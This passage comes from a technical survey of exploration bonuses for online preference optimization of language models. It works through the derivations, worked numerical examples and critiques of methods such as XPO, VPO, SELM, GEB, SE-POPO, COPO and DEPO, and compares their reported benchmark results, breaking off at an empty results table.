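PEPO approximates such a worst case by training several models, while VPO needs only one extra term. For linear rewards, the shortfall then shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of pairs, provided the data cover the relevant features well.

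If the calibration distribution consists of the chosen responses, the penalty is the usual supervised term that counters likelihood displacement. Cen and colleagues tested this version on multiple-choice science questions, with the correct answer as the chosen response. DPO's accuracy fell after 1,000 steps, while VPO's stayed steady. The test suits the method unusually well, because the chosen answer is known to be correct, not just better than the rejected one.

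### The three methods compared

| Method | Term added to the DPO loss | Responses compared | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELM | $\alpha\beta$ times the average log-probability of samples from the latest reference model | One new response, ranked with an existing pair | None for the algorithm as run; a theoretical version has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, with a factor exponential in the log-ratio limit |
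| XPO | $\alpha$ times the log-probability of samples from the original reference model | One from the current policy, one from the original reference model | Shortfall of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, without exponential growth in $1/\beta$, if each round finds the exact minimum |
| VPO, online | $\alpha\beta$ times the average log-probability of calibration responses | Two from the current policy | Regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ for linear rewards, with a factor of $e^{2C + C/\beta}$ |
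| VPO, offline | The same term with a minus sign | Fixed pairs | Shortfall of order $1/\sqrt{N}$ for linear rewards and $N$ pairs with good coverage |

XPO's bonus is nearly the same as the other methods', but XPO has the strongest theoretical case because it pairs each new response with one from a fixed reference model. If a developer adds the bonus to an existing online DPO loop but still draws both responses from the current policy, the result would be closer to online VPO, whose guarantee is no better than that of greedy sampling when beta is small.

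## Checking that the bonus targets what is uncertain

XPO's guarantee shows that an exploration bonus can reduce the number of labels needed if each round finds the exact minimum, but it doesn't show that every bonus derived from optimism steers the policy towards uncertain responses. In *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, Li, Oh and Li prove that the formula behind SELM and VPO, taken on its own, has no effect on the resulting policy. With some other penalties in place of the KL divergence, the formula pulls the policy back towards the reference model.

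### A bonus that turns out to be constant

In the optimistic objective, the bonus for a reward model $r$ is the highest score that any policy can reach on the RLHF objective under $r$. That score is $\beta \log Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is the normaliser from the derivation of DPO. As in SELM's derivation, replacing $r$ with the implicit reward $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ gives

$$\beta \log \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \;=\; \beta \log \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \;=\; \beta \log 1 \;=\; 0$$

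The bonus is zero for every policy because the KL penalty always equals the average implicit reward of the policy's own responses and cancels it. At beta 0.1, for example, both are 0.177 for policy Q and 0.013 for policy P. Training with the bonus therefore gives the same policies as plain DPO.

The implicit reward also rules out adding a constant to every reward, because it fixes $Z(x)$ at 1. Even if a constant could be added, the bonus would not distinguish P from Q.

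SELM avoids the cancellation by using a baseline, the average reward of the reference model's responses. The objection therefore applies to the formula without a baseline, which SELM doesn't use for training.

### Penalties other than the KL divergence

Many measures of distance between policies have the form $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[f(t)]$, where $t = \pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$. The choice $f(t) = t \log t - t + 1$ gives the KL divergence in the RLHF objective. Under such a penalty, a policy is the best one for the reward $\beta f'(t)$, again up to a constant for each prompt. With that constant at zero, the bonus becomes

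$$\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\, t f'(t) - f(t) \,\big]$$

The table gives its value for P and Q in units of $\beta$, with and without SELM's baseline. The reference model scores zero in every column.

| Penalty | P, no baseline | Q, no baseline | P, SELM's baseline | Q, SELM's baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, as in RLHF | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 1.94 |
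| Hellinger distance | −0.07 | −0.83 | 0.22 | 3.63 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\Vert\, \pi)$ | −0.17 | −1.94 | 0.30 | 10.07 |

In the last two rows, the bonus without a baseline is highest for the reference model, so it discourages exploration, as Li, Oh and Li argue. In the last row, this bonus equals the average log-ratio on reference samples, so it would push that average up, whereas SELM pushes it down.

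They also say that SELM's adjustment can't be extended beyond the KL divergence, but the right half of the table suggests otherwise. The following argument applies to every penalty of this form. With the baseline, the bonus is the most reward that any policy can gain over the reference model after subtracting the penalty. The reference model has zero gain and zero penalty, so the bonus can't be negative. When all rewards are equal, the reference model is the best policy and the bonus is zero. Maximising the bonus therefore moves the policy away from the reference model.

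The bonus also points in the wrong direction in one of their extensions. They include the Pearson $\chi^2$ divergence, for which $f(t) = (t-1)^2$, among the penalties that pull the policy back. With this penalty, the bonus without a baseline equals $\beta$ times the divergence, 0.23 for P and 7.11 for Q in the same units. In the proof, they treat the bonus's stationary point as a maximum, but for this divergence it is a minimum.

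### GEB's condition for optimism

To repair the bonus, Li, Oh and Li let the reward inside it depend on the reference model as well. After simplification, their General Exploratory Bonus (GEB) replaces $t$ with a function $u$ that the developer can choose. Under the usual KL penalty, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bonus}} = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\, u(x,y) - 1 \,\big]$$

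and training maximises it. If $u$ falls as $\pi(y \mid x)$ rises, the bonus rewards the policy for giving less probability to the reference model's responses. Choosing $u = 1 - \log \pi$ produces the term that SELM and XPO use, and a longer expression produces VPO's. Li, Oh and Li thus count all three implemented terms as valid cases of their own bonus, and they accept that these terms work in practice. Their criticism is of the theory behind them.

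Their test for optimism uses a sampling policy $\pi_s$, which describes how often all the policies up to the current round have together generated each response. A bonus is optimistic if

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \pi_s(y \mid x)} \left( \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bonus}}}{\partial \pi(y \mid x)} \right) < 0$$

The inner derivative is the pressure that the bonus puts on the probability of a response. If the current policy gives two responses equally often, the condition requires this pressure to be lower for the one that past policies gave more often.

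Nobody can compute $\pi_s$ for a language model, so Li, Oh and Li substitute the reference model. This substitute goes out of date as soon as the policy changes. Suppose the first batch comes from the original reference model, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for A, B, C and D, and an equally large second batch comes from Q. D then makes up half of the combined data, and C, the least common response, makes up 11.5%. With a fixed reference model, D still counts as the least explored response. If the developer resets the reference model to Q, B counts as the least explored, although it made up 30% of the first batch.

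**One bonus from the GEB family.** With $u = 2 - \pi$, the bonus is, up to a constant, $-\beta$ times the average probability that the policy gives to the reference model's responses. In units of $\beta$, it is −0.30 for the reference model, −0.32 for P and −0.12 for Q, so Q gets the highest value. The pressure on a response's probability is minus its reference probability, −0.4 for A and −0.1 for D. Every response is pushed down, but D the least, so D's probability rises after the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The bonus lies between −1 and 0 in the same units, so training can't increase it without limit by driving one response's probability towards zero, as it can with SELM's term.

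The condition does not cover the start of training. It compares responses that have the same probability under the current policy but different probabilities under the reference model, and no such responses exist while the policy is still a copy of the reference model. The next table shows the push that each bonus gives to each logit at that point, in units of $\beta$ times the bonus weight, when every response has its own logit.

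| Bonus, averaged over reference responses | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log \pi$ (SELM, XPO) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $-\pi$ | −0.040 | 0 | +0.020 | +0.020 |
| $\operatorname{arctanh}(1-\pi)$ | −0.014 | +0.001 | +0.007 | +0.006 |
| $1/\pi$ | +0.600 | +0.200 | −0.200 | −0.600 |

All four bonuses satisfy the condition, and Li, Oh and Li use the last three in their experiments. But $1/\pi$ initially pushes the policy towards the most common response and away from the rarest, because $1/\pi$ grows fastest when an already rare response becomes rarer. In practice, the bonus covers only the responses that the reference model generates. A very rare response seldom appears among them, so it is usually not pushed down. Sampling may therefore make this bonus encourage more exploration than its exact formula would.

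Even the bonus $-\pi$ helps rare responses only slightly. Its push on a response's logit is proportional to the response's current probability, so a response that the policy gives once in a billion samples gets almost no push.

The same problem of scale affects complete responses, whose probabilities are tiny. In one experiment, Li, Oh and Li used a weight of 50 for the $-\pi$ bonus and 0.05 for the $1/\pi$ bonus. For a response with a log-probability of −40, $\pi$ is about $4 \times 10^{-18}$ and $1/\pi$ is about $2 \times 10^{17}$. The $-\pi$ bonus would have no noticeable effect, and the $1/\pi$ bonus would overwhelm the DPO loss. The code probably uses some rescaled probability, such as an average per token, but Li, Oh and Li don't mention one when they describe the implementation.

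Li, Oh and Li also compute the bonus only on rejected responses, to avoid lowering the probability of preferred ones. They argue that this keeps the bonus optimistic because rejected responses lie in regions the model has explored little. But the bonus lowers the probability of the responses it is computed on. If rejected responses came from unexplored regions, computing the bonus only on them would push the policy away from those regions.

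### Exploring by the chance of winning

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, start from a different weakness, which is that the number of labels required by XPO's guarantee grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. They trace this to the second response in each pair, which determines how much a label reveals.

Suppose one candidate's reward is 6 higher than a weak opponent's, and a second candidate's is 7 higher. They beat the opponent in 99.75% and 99.91% of comparisons. A developer needs about 5,500 comparisons for each candidate to separate these rates by two standard errors, and that number nearly triples with each point added to both candidates' rewards. If the two candidates are compared with each other instead, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about 15 comparisons separate that rate from 50%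 by two standard errors.

Their method is called SE-POPO (Self-Exploring Preference-Incentive Online Preference Optimization). It changes the bonus and the source of the second response. The bonus is the policy's average chance of winning, as its own implicit rewards predict it, against a fixed policy called the sampler:

$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi_{\mathrm{sam}}}\left[ \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)} \right) \right]$$

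$G$ is 0.508 for P and 0.591 for Q when the reference model is the sampler and beta is 0.1. The bonus therefore favours Q, as optimism requires. But $G$ cannot exceed 1 for any policy, so a response with an implausibly high implicit reward gains little over one that already wins almost always.

SE-POPO then improves the sampler in stages:

1. Use the reference model as the first sampler.
2. For a fixed number of rounds, draw one response from the current policy and one from the sampler, label the pair, and train on the DPO loss plus the bonus.
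3. Make the resulting policy the new sampler and repeat.

Each stage can make progress even when the sampler is poor. Suppose the best response has a reward 5 higher than the sampler's response, so it wins 99.3% of comparisons. If a stage finds a response whose win rate is within 5 percentage points of that, the new response wins at least 94.3% of the time, so its reward is at least 2.8 higher than the sampler's. After a number of stages roughly equal to the reward range, the sampler is good enough for comparisons to be informative.

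Chen, Chen and colleagues show why that is sufficient. If a candidate's reward exceeds the sampler's by at most 1, its shortfall in reward is at most $20 R_{\max}$ times its shortfall in win probability, where $R_{\max}$ is the reward range. The exponential factor arises only for larger gaps. They conclude that SE-POPO comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward after a number of labels proportional to

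$$\frac{d\, R_{\max}^7}{\varepsilon^2}$$

up to logarithms, where $d$ is the number of features that describe a pair. In XPO's bound, the corresponding factor is $e^{4R_{\max}}$. At a range of 3, the two factors are about 2,200 and 163,000, and at a range of 10 they are $10^7$ and $2 \times 10^{17}$. The bounds differ in other constants, so the ratio between them isn't a forecast of labels saved.

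The result answers a question that Xie and colleagues had left open, but it holds only under several conditions. The main theorem assumes that win probabilities are linear in known features, although an appendix extends it to more general models. The theorem also measures reward without the KL penalty and requires beta to shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of rounds. For 10,000 rounds, this suggests a beta below 0.01.

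SE-POPO and XPO conflict on where the second response should come from. XPO draws it from the original reference model, and this choice keeps its bound from growing exponentially as beta falls. By the reasoning of Chen, Chen and colleagues, that model soon loses almost every comparison, so the labels reveal little. A small beta and a wide reward range often occur together, and a developer who follows one proof loses the guarantee of the other.

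**The simplified bonus.** Computing $G$ during training requires new responses from a policy that changes at every step. Chen, Chen and colleagues found this too slow and dropped the part that depends on those responses, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\mathrm{sam}}}\left[ \sigma\left( -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)} \right) \right]$$

They prove that the guarantee still holds after this change when beta is small enough. The simplified bonus is 0.504 for P and 0.548 for Q. While the log-ratios are small, the bonus behaves almost exactly like the SELM term with a quarter of the weight, since $\sigma(-z)$ is close to $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{z}{4}$. The two differ once the sampler's response becomes much less likely. At beta 0.1, a log-ratio of −30 reduces the push to 18% of its initial strength, while SELM's stays constant. The simplified bonus therefore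 removes the risk of an objective without a minimum, but early in training it explores no differently from the methods it is meant to improve on.

Like XPO, it produced somewhat longer answers than plain DPO. Chen, Chen and colleagues attribute this in both methods to the pressure to lower the log-ratios of sampled responses. They suspect that the full bonus would counteract it, but they couldn't run that version.

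### Counting visits to similar responses

None of these bonuses keeps a record of what the model has already tried. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, add one. Their method, COPO (Count-based Online Preference Optimization), trains the policy to maximise

$$-\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,y) + \lambda}} \right]$$

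where $N(x,y)$ is the number of earlier visits to a response and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the fraction finite.

Suppose the loop has generated A 100 times, B 80 times, C 15 times and D never. With $\lambda = 1$, the fractions are 0.10, 0.11, 0.25 and 1. If the policy still equals the reference model and each response has its own logit, the bonus pushes the logits by −0.049, −0.034, +0.005 and +0.078 in units of $\alpha$. Unlike SELM's term, the bonus acts from the first step and pushes D much more strongly than C. After the loop had generated D 100 times, the push would disappear, regardless of the probability the reference model gives D. But the push is still proportional to the response's current probability.

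Bai and colleagues derive the square root by starting with rewards that are linear in known features. Among the reward models that are plausible given past comparisons, the optimistic choice is the one that gives the policy the highest reward. This choice adds a term to the policy's estimated reward that is large when the data cover its responses poorly. If every response is a separate feature, the term becomes a function of visit counts.

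The paper states that the term then equals the average in the COPO objective. In fact, the average is usually larger. Take a policy that gives two responses half the time each, with counts of 4 and 100, and ignore $\lambda$. The average of $1/\sqrt{N}$ is 0.30, whereas the original term is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5^2}{4} + \frac{0.5^2}{100}} \approx 0.25$$

The original term and the count agree only if one response has all the probability. Overestimating uncertainty matters little, because the bonus is still optimistic. A more important difference is that the original term depends on comparisons between responses, while the count tracks single visits. Comparing a response with an exact copy of itself a hundred times adds 200 visits to the count but gives no information about the response's quality.

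Bai and colleagues prove that regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Their proof covers a learner that fits a separate reward model and finds the exact optimistic policy, and the constant in the regret bound grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. COPO instead combines the DPO loss with estimated counts and otherwise follows SELM's practical loop.

**Counting with coin flips.** A language model almost never writes the same long response twice, so exact counts would nearly all be zero or one. COPO estimates a pseudo-count, which also reflects visits to similar responses:

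1. Feed each generated response, together with its prompt, through a fixed language model and take the last hidden state.
2. Give each occurrence a random label made of many coin flips, each +1 or −1.
3. Train a small network to predict the labels from the hidden states by minimising squared error.
4. Average the squares of the network's outputs for a response. The result estimates one divided by its number of visits.

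The method works because random ±1 labels cancel out when averaged. If the network is trained on a hidden state once, the best prediction is its label, and the average square is 1. If it is trained on the same state four times, with a new random label each time, the best prediction is the average of the four labels. The expected square of that average is 1/4, which is the estimate. With 100 visits, the estimate is 1/100.

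Each round of COPO uses new prompts, so hidden states hardly ever repeat exactly. If the network memorised every label, every response would appear to have been visited once and would get the same bonus. The counts are informative only if the network has to give similar outputs for similar hidden states. Its two hidden layers have 32 and 20 units, which makes complete memorisation unlikely, but the network's capacity then determines which hidden states get similar outputs.

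The training data also contain no example of a response with zero visits, so the network's output for an entirely new kind of response depends on how it extrapolates. An output near zero would mark that response as thoroughly explored.

Bai and colleagues report that one model's responses became longer in the last round, and they suspect that the exploration term is the cause. An answer's length can make its hidden state differ from those of earlier answers, so the bonus may reward a longer answer as if it contained a new idea.

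### Measuring which comparisons are missing

A visit count can't show whether two responses have been compared with each other. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures uncertainty for pairs of responses, using a method called DEPO (data-dependent exploration for preference optimization).

DEPO represents each response by a list of numbers $\phi(x,y)$. To obtain it, the developer runs the response through a frozen copy of the reference model, averages the last-layer hidden states over its tokens, and compresses the result to 512 numbers with a fixed random projection. A pair's representation is the difference between its two responses, $\psi = \phi(x,y) - \phi(x,y')$. The record of past comparisons is a matrix:

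$$V = \lambda I + \sum_{s} \psi_s \psi_s^{\top}, \qquad b(x,y,y') = c\,\sqrt{\psi^{\top} V^{-1} \psi}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $\lambda$ is a small constant and $c$ is a multiplier. The radius $b$ bounds the likely error in the estimated reward difference between the two responses.

**An example in two dimensions.** Suppose that representations have only two coordinates, $\lambda$ and $c$ are both 1, and the loop has labelled 27 pairs. In 24 of them, the responses differed by one unit in the first coordinate, and in the other 3 by one unit in the second. Then

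$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 + 24 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 + 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 25 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The next table gives the radius for three possible new pairs, before and after the loop labels one more pair, whose difference is (0.6, 0.8).

| Difference between the responses | Radius before | Radius after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | $\sqrt{1/25} = 0.200$ | 0.199 |
| (0, 1) | $\sqrt{1/4} = 0.500$ | 0.465 |
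| (0.6, 0.8) | $\sqrt{0.36/25 + 0.64/4} = 0.418$ | 0.385 |

The new label also reduces the uncertainty about pairs that differ mostly in the second coordinate, because it gives some information about that coordinate. It adds almost no information about the first coordinate, which past comparisons already cover well.

By definition, DEPO's bonus is SE-POPO's chance of winning with the radius added inside the logistic function:

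$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi_{\mathrm{sam}}}\left[ \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)} + b(x,y,y') \right) \right]$$

If two responses have equal implicit rewards, a radius of 0.2 raises the predicted chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.55, and a radius of 0.5 raises it to 0.62. The policy can raise this bonus by giving responses that differ from the sampler's in poorly tested ways.

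**A sign that points the wrong way.** Like SE-POPO, DEPO drops the current policy's own response $y$ to avoid generating text during training. From the definition above, what remains should be

$$\sigma\left( -\,\beta \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)} + b \right)$$

The practical objective in Zhang, Tang and colleagues' paper has a plus sign in front of the first term. Because training maximises this objective, the bonus would make the sampler's responses more likely, which is the opposite of exploration. The definition implies a minus sign, which SE-POPO's simplified bonus has. The plus sign is probably a misprint, but if the code also has it, the experiments tested a bonus that favours familiar responses.

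Correcting the sign leaves a second problem. The practical objective evaluates the radius $b$ only on pairs that the loop has already labelled, where the policy can't change it. The radius therefore no longer rewards the policy for moving towards uncertain responses. It only rescales the push on the sampler's response, in proportion to the slope of the logistic function. At the start of training, that slope is 0.2475 for a radius of 0.2 and 0.2350 for a radius of 0.5, so the more uncertain pair gets a slightly weaker push.

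The default settings make even this effect negligible. DEPO sets the multiplier so that the median pair has a radius of about 0.02, which changes the push by 0.01% at the start of training and by at most about 2% later. Without the radius, the corrected objective is SE-POPO's simplified bonus. If the code follows the printed objective in this respect, the measured uncertainty can explain almost none of any difference between the two methods' results.

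Scaling by the median also keeps the typical radius at 0.02 as comparisons accumulate, whereas in the theory the radius shrinks and exploration fades. The scaled radius therefore shows only which pairs are less certain than others in the same data.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues bound the regret, which is the shortfall in win probability over $T$ rounds. In general, the exploration part of their bound grows as $d\sqrt{T}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. For tasks on which the sampled pairs vary by at least $\gamma$ in every direction, they replace it with a bound whose main term is $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$. They describe this as an improvement, but apart from logarithms it is never better than the general bound. They assume that no pair's representation is longer than 1, so the average squared length, which adds up the variation in all $d$ directions, is at most 1. This means $\gamma$ can't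 exceed $1/d$, so $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$ is at least $d\sqrt{T}$. Both bounds also contain a factor that is exponential in the size of the rewards, which SE-POPO's analysis avoids.

### Preferences that no single reward explains

All of these methods assume that one reward per response can explain the preferences. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*. When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no response is best, so they look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a policy that no opponent can beat after allowing for a KL penalty on both sides.

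Exploration then has to find opponents that reveal a policy's weaknesses, as well as good responses for the policy to give. For example, if the data compare only A and B, a policy that always gives A can look excellent even though C would beat it.

Sampling from the current policy can fail here too. Nan and colleagues construct a problem in which the standard iterative method stays a constant distance from the equilibrium until it has collected enough samples, and the number needed grows as $e^{1/(4\beta)}$. By their formula, the method still has a 90% chance of having made no progress after about 100 samples at beta 0.03, and after about 1.8 billion at beta 0.01.

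Their remedy, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), trains a separate explorer policy to act as an opponent in poorly covered parts of the game. Each new pair contains one response from the explorer and one from an earlier policy. Like XPO, ENPO adds a term, but ENPO's raises the probability of the learner's own recent samples, whereas XPO's lowers the probability of reference responses. ENPO's term stabilises the policy, while the explorer searches. Nan and colleagues prove that ENPO removes the exponential dependence on $1/\beta$. DENPO (Direct ENPO), the version for language models, replaces the exact search for an opponent with an approximation.

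### Where the signs of uncertainty mislead

The methods that assume a reward differ on two kinds of response. The first is garbled text that the reference model almost never writes. Judges have already rejected similar text, so its quality is known and another label would be wasted. The second is a stock reply that the model often gives but whose quality is unknown because it appears in no comparison.

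| Method | Sign of uncertainty | Garbled text | Stock reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEB with the bonus $-\pi$ | Low probability under the reference model | Encourages it | Discourages it |
| SE-POPO, simplified bonus | Absence from the sampler's responses | Encourages it | Discourages it |
| COPO | Few visits to similar hidden states | Encourages it if its hidden state looks new | Discourages it after many visits |
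| DEPO, as defined | Few comparisons with a similar difference | Gives it little bonus | Encourages it |

The mistake about the stock reply usually does little harm, because an online loop soon compares a response that the model often gives. COPO is an exception because, although a new response that ranks in the middle is left out of the pair, as in SELM, COPO's network still counts the visit. Encouraging garbled text can use up labels in every round, although the DPO loss works against such text once the pairs include it.

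DEPO's definition handles both cases correctly, but it relies on the representation to capture what judges care about. Suppose two 300-token answers differ only in one date, which is wrong in one of them. Their hidden states, averaged over all tokens, may be almost identical. The radius is then close to zero, even if a judge would always choose the answer with the correct date.

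## Testing whether exploration saves comparisons

The purpose of an exploration bonus is to find good responses with fewer labelled comparisons. The direct test is to count how many labels training with the bonus and ordinary online DPO each need to reach the same quality. Most published experiments instead give both methods the same number of labels and compare the final models. Models trained with the bonus usually score one to three points higher in tests by its inventors, but the advantage is less reliable when other researchers repeat those tests.

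### Labels needed to reach a fixed quality

On a plot of quality against labels, the number of labels saved is the horizontal distance between the two models' curves. A final win rate gives only the vertical distance at one point, and converting that to labels requires knowing how steeply the curves rise. Suppose the model with the bonus leads by 2 points after 60,000 labels. If ordinary DPO is gaining 10 points per 20,000 labels, it needs another 4,000 to catch up, so the bonus has saved 6% of the labels. If it is gaining 1 point per 20,000, it needs another 40,000, and the saving is 40%. If it has stopped improving, it never catches up, but this can also happen because the learning rate or beta was badly chosen.

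The bonus can also raise scores without improving the data, because it changes the loss and so affects the trained model even when the comparisons are the same. The first round provides a simple check. Both methods train on responses from the same starting model, so a lead after that round can't come from better exploration. A stricter check is to train ordinary DPO on the pairs the exploring model collected and see whether the advantage remains.

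A sound test would therefore work as follows:

1. Choose the target quality before training, and measure it on separate prompts with a judge other than the labeller.
2. Give both methods the same starting model, prompts, labeller, source of responses and computing time, and tune the online DPO baseline as carefully as the bonus.
3. Evaluate the models often enough to see when each one first reaches the target.
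4. Repeat the whole comparison with several random seeds.
5. Count every label, including those spent on tuning.

The count has to include comparisons that never become training pairs. Ranking three responses can take three comparisons. Finding the best and worst of eight takes at least ten, even if the judge is always consistent.

### SELM against iterative DPO

Zhang and colleagues tested SELM over three rounds on UltraFeedback, which contains about 61,000 preference pairs. The labeller was PairRM, a ranking model with 0.4 billion parameters. The baseline, iterative DPO, followed the same steps without the bonus. They tuned the batch size, learning rate and number of rounds for the baseline and then reused those settings for SELM, so the baseline wasn't weak.

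The experiments started from two models, Zephyr-7B-SFT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Zephyr first went through a round of ordinary DPO, which both methods shared. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model judges each response against one from a strong reference model. The length control corrects for the judge's bias toward longer answers.

| Starting model | Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
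|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | Iterative DPO | 8.01 | 20.53 | 22.12 | 22.19 |
| Zephyr | SELM | 8.01 | 20.52 | 21.84 | 24.25 |
| Llama-3 | Iterative DPO | 22.92 | 30.89 | 33.91 | 33.17 |
| Llama-3 | SELM | 22.92 | 31.09 | 33.53 | 34.67 |

Zhang and colleagues report that SELM improved Zephyr by 16.24 points, while iterative DPO alone improved it by 14.18. With Llama-3, the gains were 11.75 and 10.25. In both cases, iterative DPO accounts for 87% of SELM's improvement.

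With both models, SELM was about level with iterative DPO after one round, slightly behind after two and clearly ahead only after the third. Exploration could produce this pattern, since it hurts results at first and helps once the new comparisons are in the data. But SELM's lead also depends on iterative DPO having stalled in its last round, when it gained 0.07 points with Zephyr and lost 0.74 with Llama-3.

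The differences are also close to the precision of AlpacaEval. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 22% has a standard error of about 1.5 points if each verdict is a simple win or loss. Comparing two models on the same prompts is somewhat more precise, but leads of 2.06 and 1.50 points are still weak evidence. On MT-Bench, SELM's final scores were 7.61 and 8.25, against 7.46 and 8.18 for DPO. The averages over six academic benchmarks differed by 0.5 points for Zephyr and 0.2 for Llama-3.

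In head-to-head comparisons on the AlpacaEval prompts, SELM trained from Zephyr beat iterative DPO even when DPO had twice the data. This would be a large saving, but it's hard to reconcile with the table. If the comparison is between one round of SELM and two of DPO, DPO has the higher win rate against the common reference model, 22.12 to SELM's 20.52. If DPO was instead given additional data after it had stopped improving, the result shows that more data of the same sort didn't help DPO, but not how many labels SELM saved to reach a given quality.

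### XPO with a quarter of the responses

In their preprint, Xie and colleagues compared XPO with iterative DPO and with a published model from the same training pipeline. All three started from the same fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B. For each prompt, XPO and iterative DPO each generated two responses and compared them. The published model's developers generated eight and paired the best with the worst, so XPO used a quarter as many responses. In the table below, Arena-Hard is a set of difficult user requests for which a model judges the answers, and GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

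| Model | Responses per prompt | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 9.08 | 9.4 | 73.46 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 2 | 27.33 | 24.9 | 72.93 |
| XPO, round 3 | 2 | 29.35 | 27.2 | 75.97 |
| Published model | 8 | 31.7 | 23.1 | 78.62 |

XPO and iterative DPO without a bonus both beat the published model on Arena-Hard with a quarter of the responses. XPO scored lower than the published model on AlpacaEval and GSM8K. These results suggest that two responses per prompt can do nearly as well as eight, with or without a bonus in the loss. The bonus accounts for at most the difference between the second and third rows, which is about 2 points on each chat benchmark and 3 on GSM8K.

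Xie and colleagues warn that win rates on both chat benchmarks can vary by up to 3 or 4 points between runs with different seeds. The measured advantage is smaller than that. They call the experiment preliminary and leave a fuller evaluation to later work. They nevertheless claim in the preprint's abstract that XPO needs fewer samples than DPO variants without exploration. In the abstract of the ICLR 2025 version, they present the work as theoretical and no longer make this claim.

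Xie and colleagues set the bonus to zero in the third round, so the final model's loss was ordinary DPO. Its lead must therefore come from the first two rounds, either through the responses that the exploring models generated or through chance. This favours the explanation that exploration produced better data. XPO was 1.13 points behind on AlpacaEval after the first round, which is also consistent with exploration lowering scores at first.

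### Retests in a common training loop

In *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, Li, Oh and Li compared SELM, XPO and VPO with their own GEB bonuses. They trained every method for three rounds in the same loop, with the same UltraFeedback prompts and the same 8-billion-parameter reward model as labeller, which isolates the bonus terms. They then sampled 64 responses to each held-out prompt and calculated how often these responses beat the starting model's.

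| Method | Mistral-Instruct | Lead over DPO | Llama-3-8B-SFT | Lead over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 78.42 | | 73.11 | |
| SELM | 77.56 | −0.86 | 74.19 | +1.08 |
| XPO | 79.71 | +1.29 | 72.40 | −0.71 |
| VPO | 78.57 | +0.15 | 71.61 | −1.50 |
| GEB, $-\pi$ | 81.00 | +2.58 | 74.34 | +1.23 |
| GEB, $1/\pi$ | 80.00 | +1.58 | 74.76 | +1.65 |
| GEB, $\operatorname{arctanh}(1-\pi)$ | 79.71 | +1.29 | 74.98 | +1.87 |

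In these retests, SELM, XPO and VPO each beat DPO with one starting model and lost to it with the other. Averaged over the two models, SELM gained 0.1 points, XPO gained 0.3 and VPO lost 0.7. The results don't reproduce a dependable advantage for any of the three methods, though they don't show that any is harmful either.

The GEB bonuses beat DPO in all six cases, and in all twelve cases where Li, Oh and Li replaced the KL penalty with one of two other penalties. This consistency is better evidence than any single lead, but the eighteen comparisons share only six DPO baselines, so one unlucky baseline run would inflate three results. Results outside the training prompts were less uniform. On AlpacaEval, with Llama-3 and the KL penalty, DPO scored 25.72 and the GEB bonuses scored 28.27, 26.10 and 24.90. The bonus that scored 24.90 had the highest win rate on held-out prompts.

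Sampling 64 responses per prompt makes the evaluation of each model precise, but it doesn't measure how much the results would vary if the model were retrained. Li, Oh and Li list a version of the bonus that is constant under the KL penalty, and its scores are identical to DPO's to the last digit. Using two independent DPO runs for those rows would have been an easy way to show how much of a 1-point lead is noise.

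### DEPO's comparison of four methods

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared DEPO with DPO, XPO and SE-POPO, the method that rewards a policy's predicted chance of winning. All four started from the same Llama-3-8B model and used the same UltraFeedback prompts, labeller and source of responses, again for three rounds. The next table gives the final scores. The first two rows show win rates against the starting model, as judged by the same labeller.

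| Measure | DPO | XPO | SE-POPO | DEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
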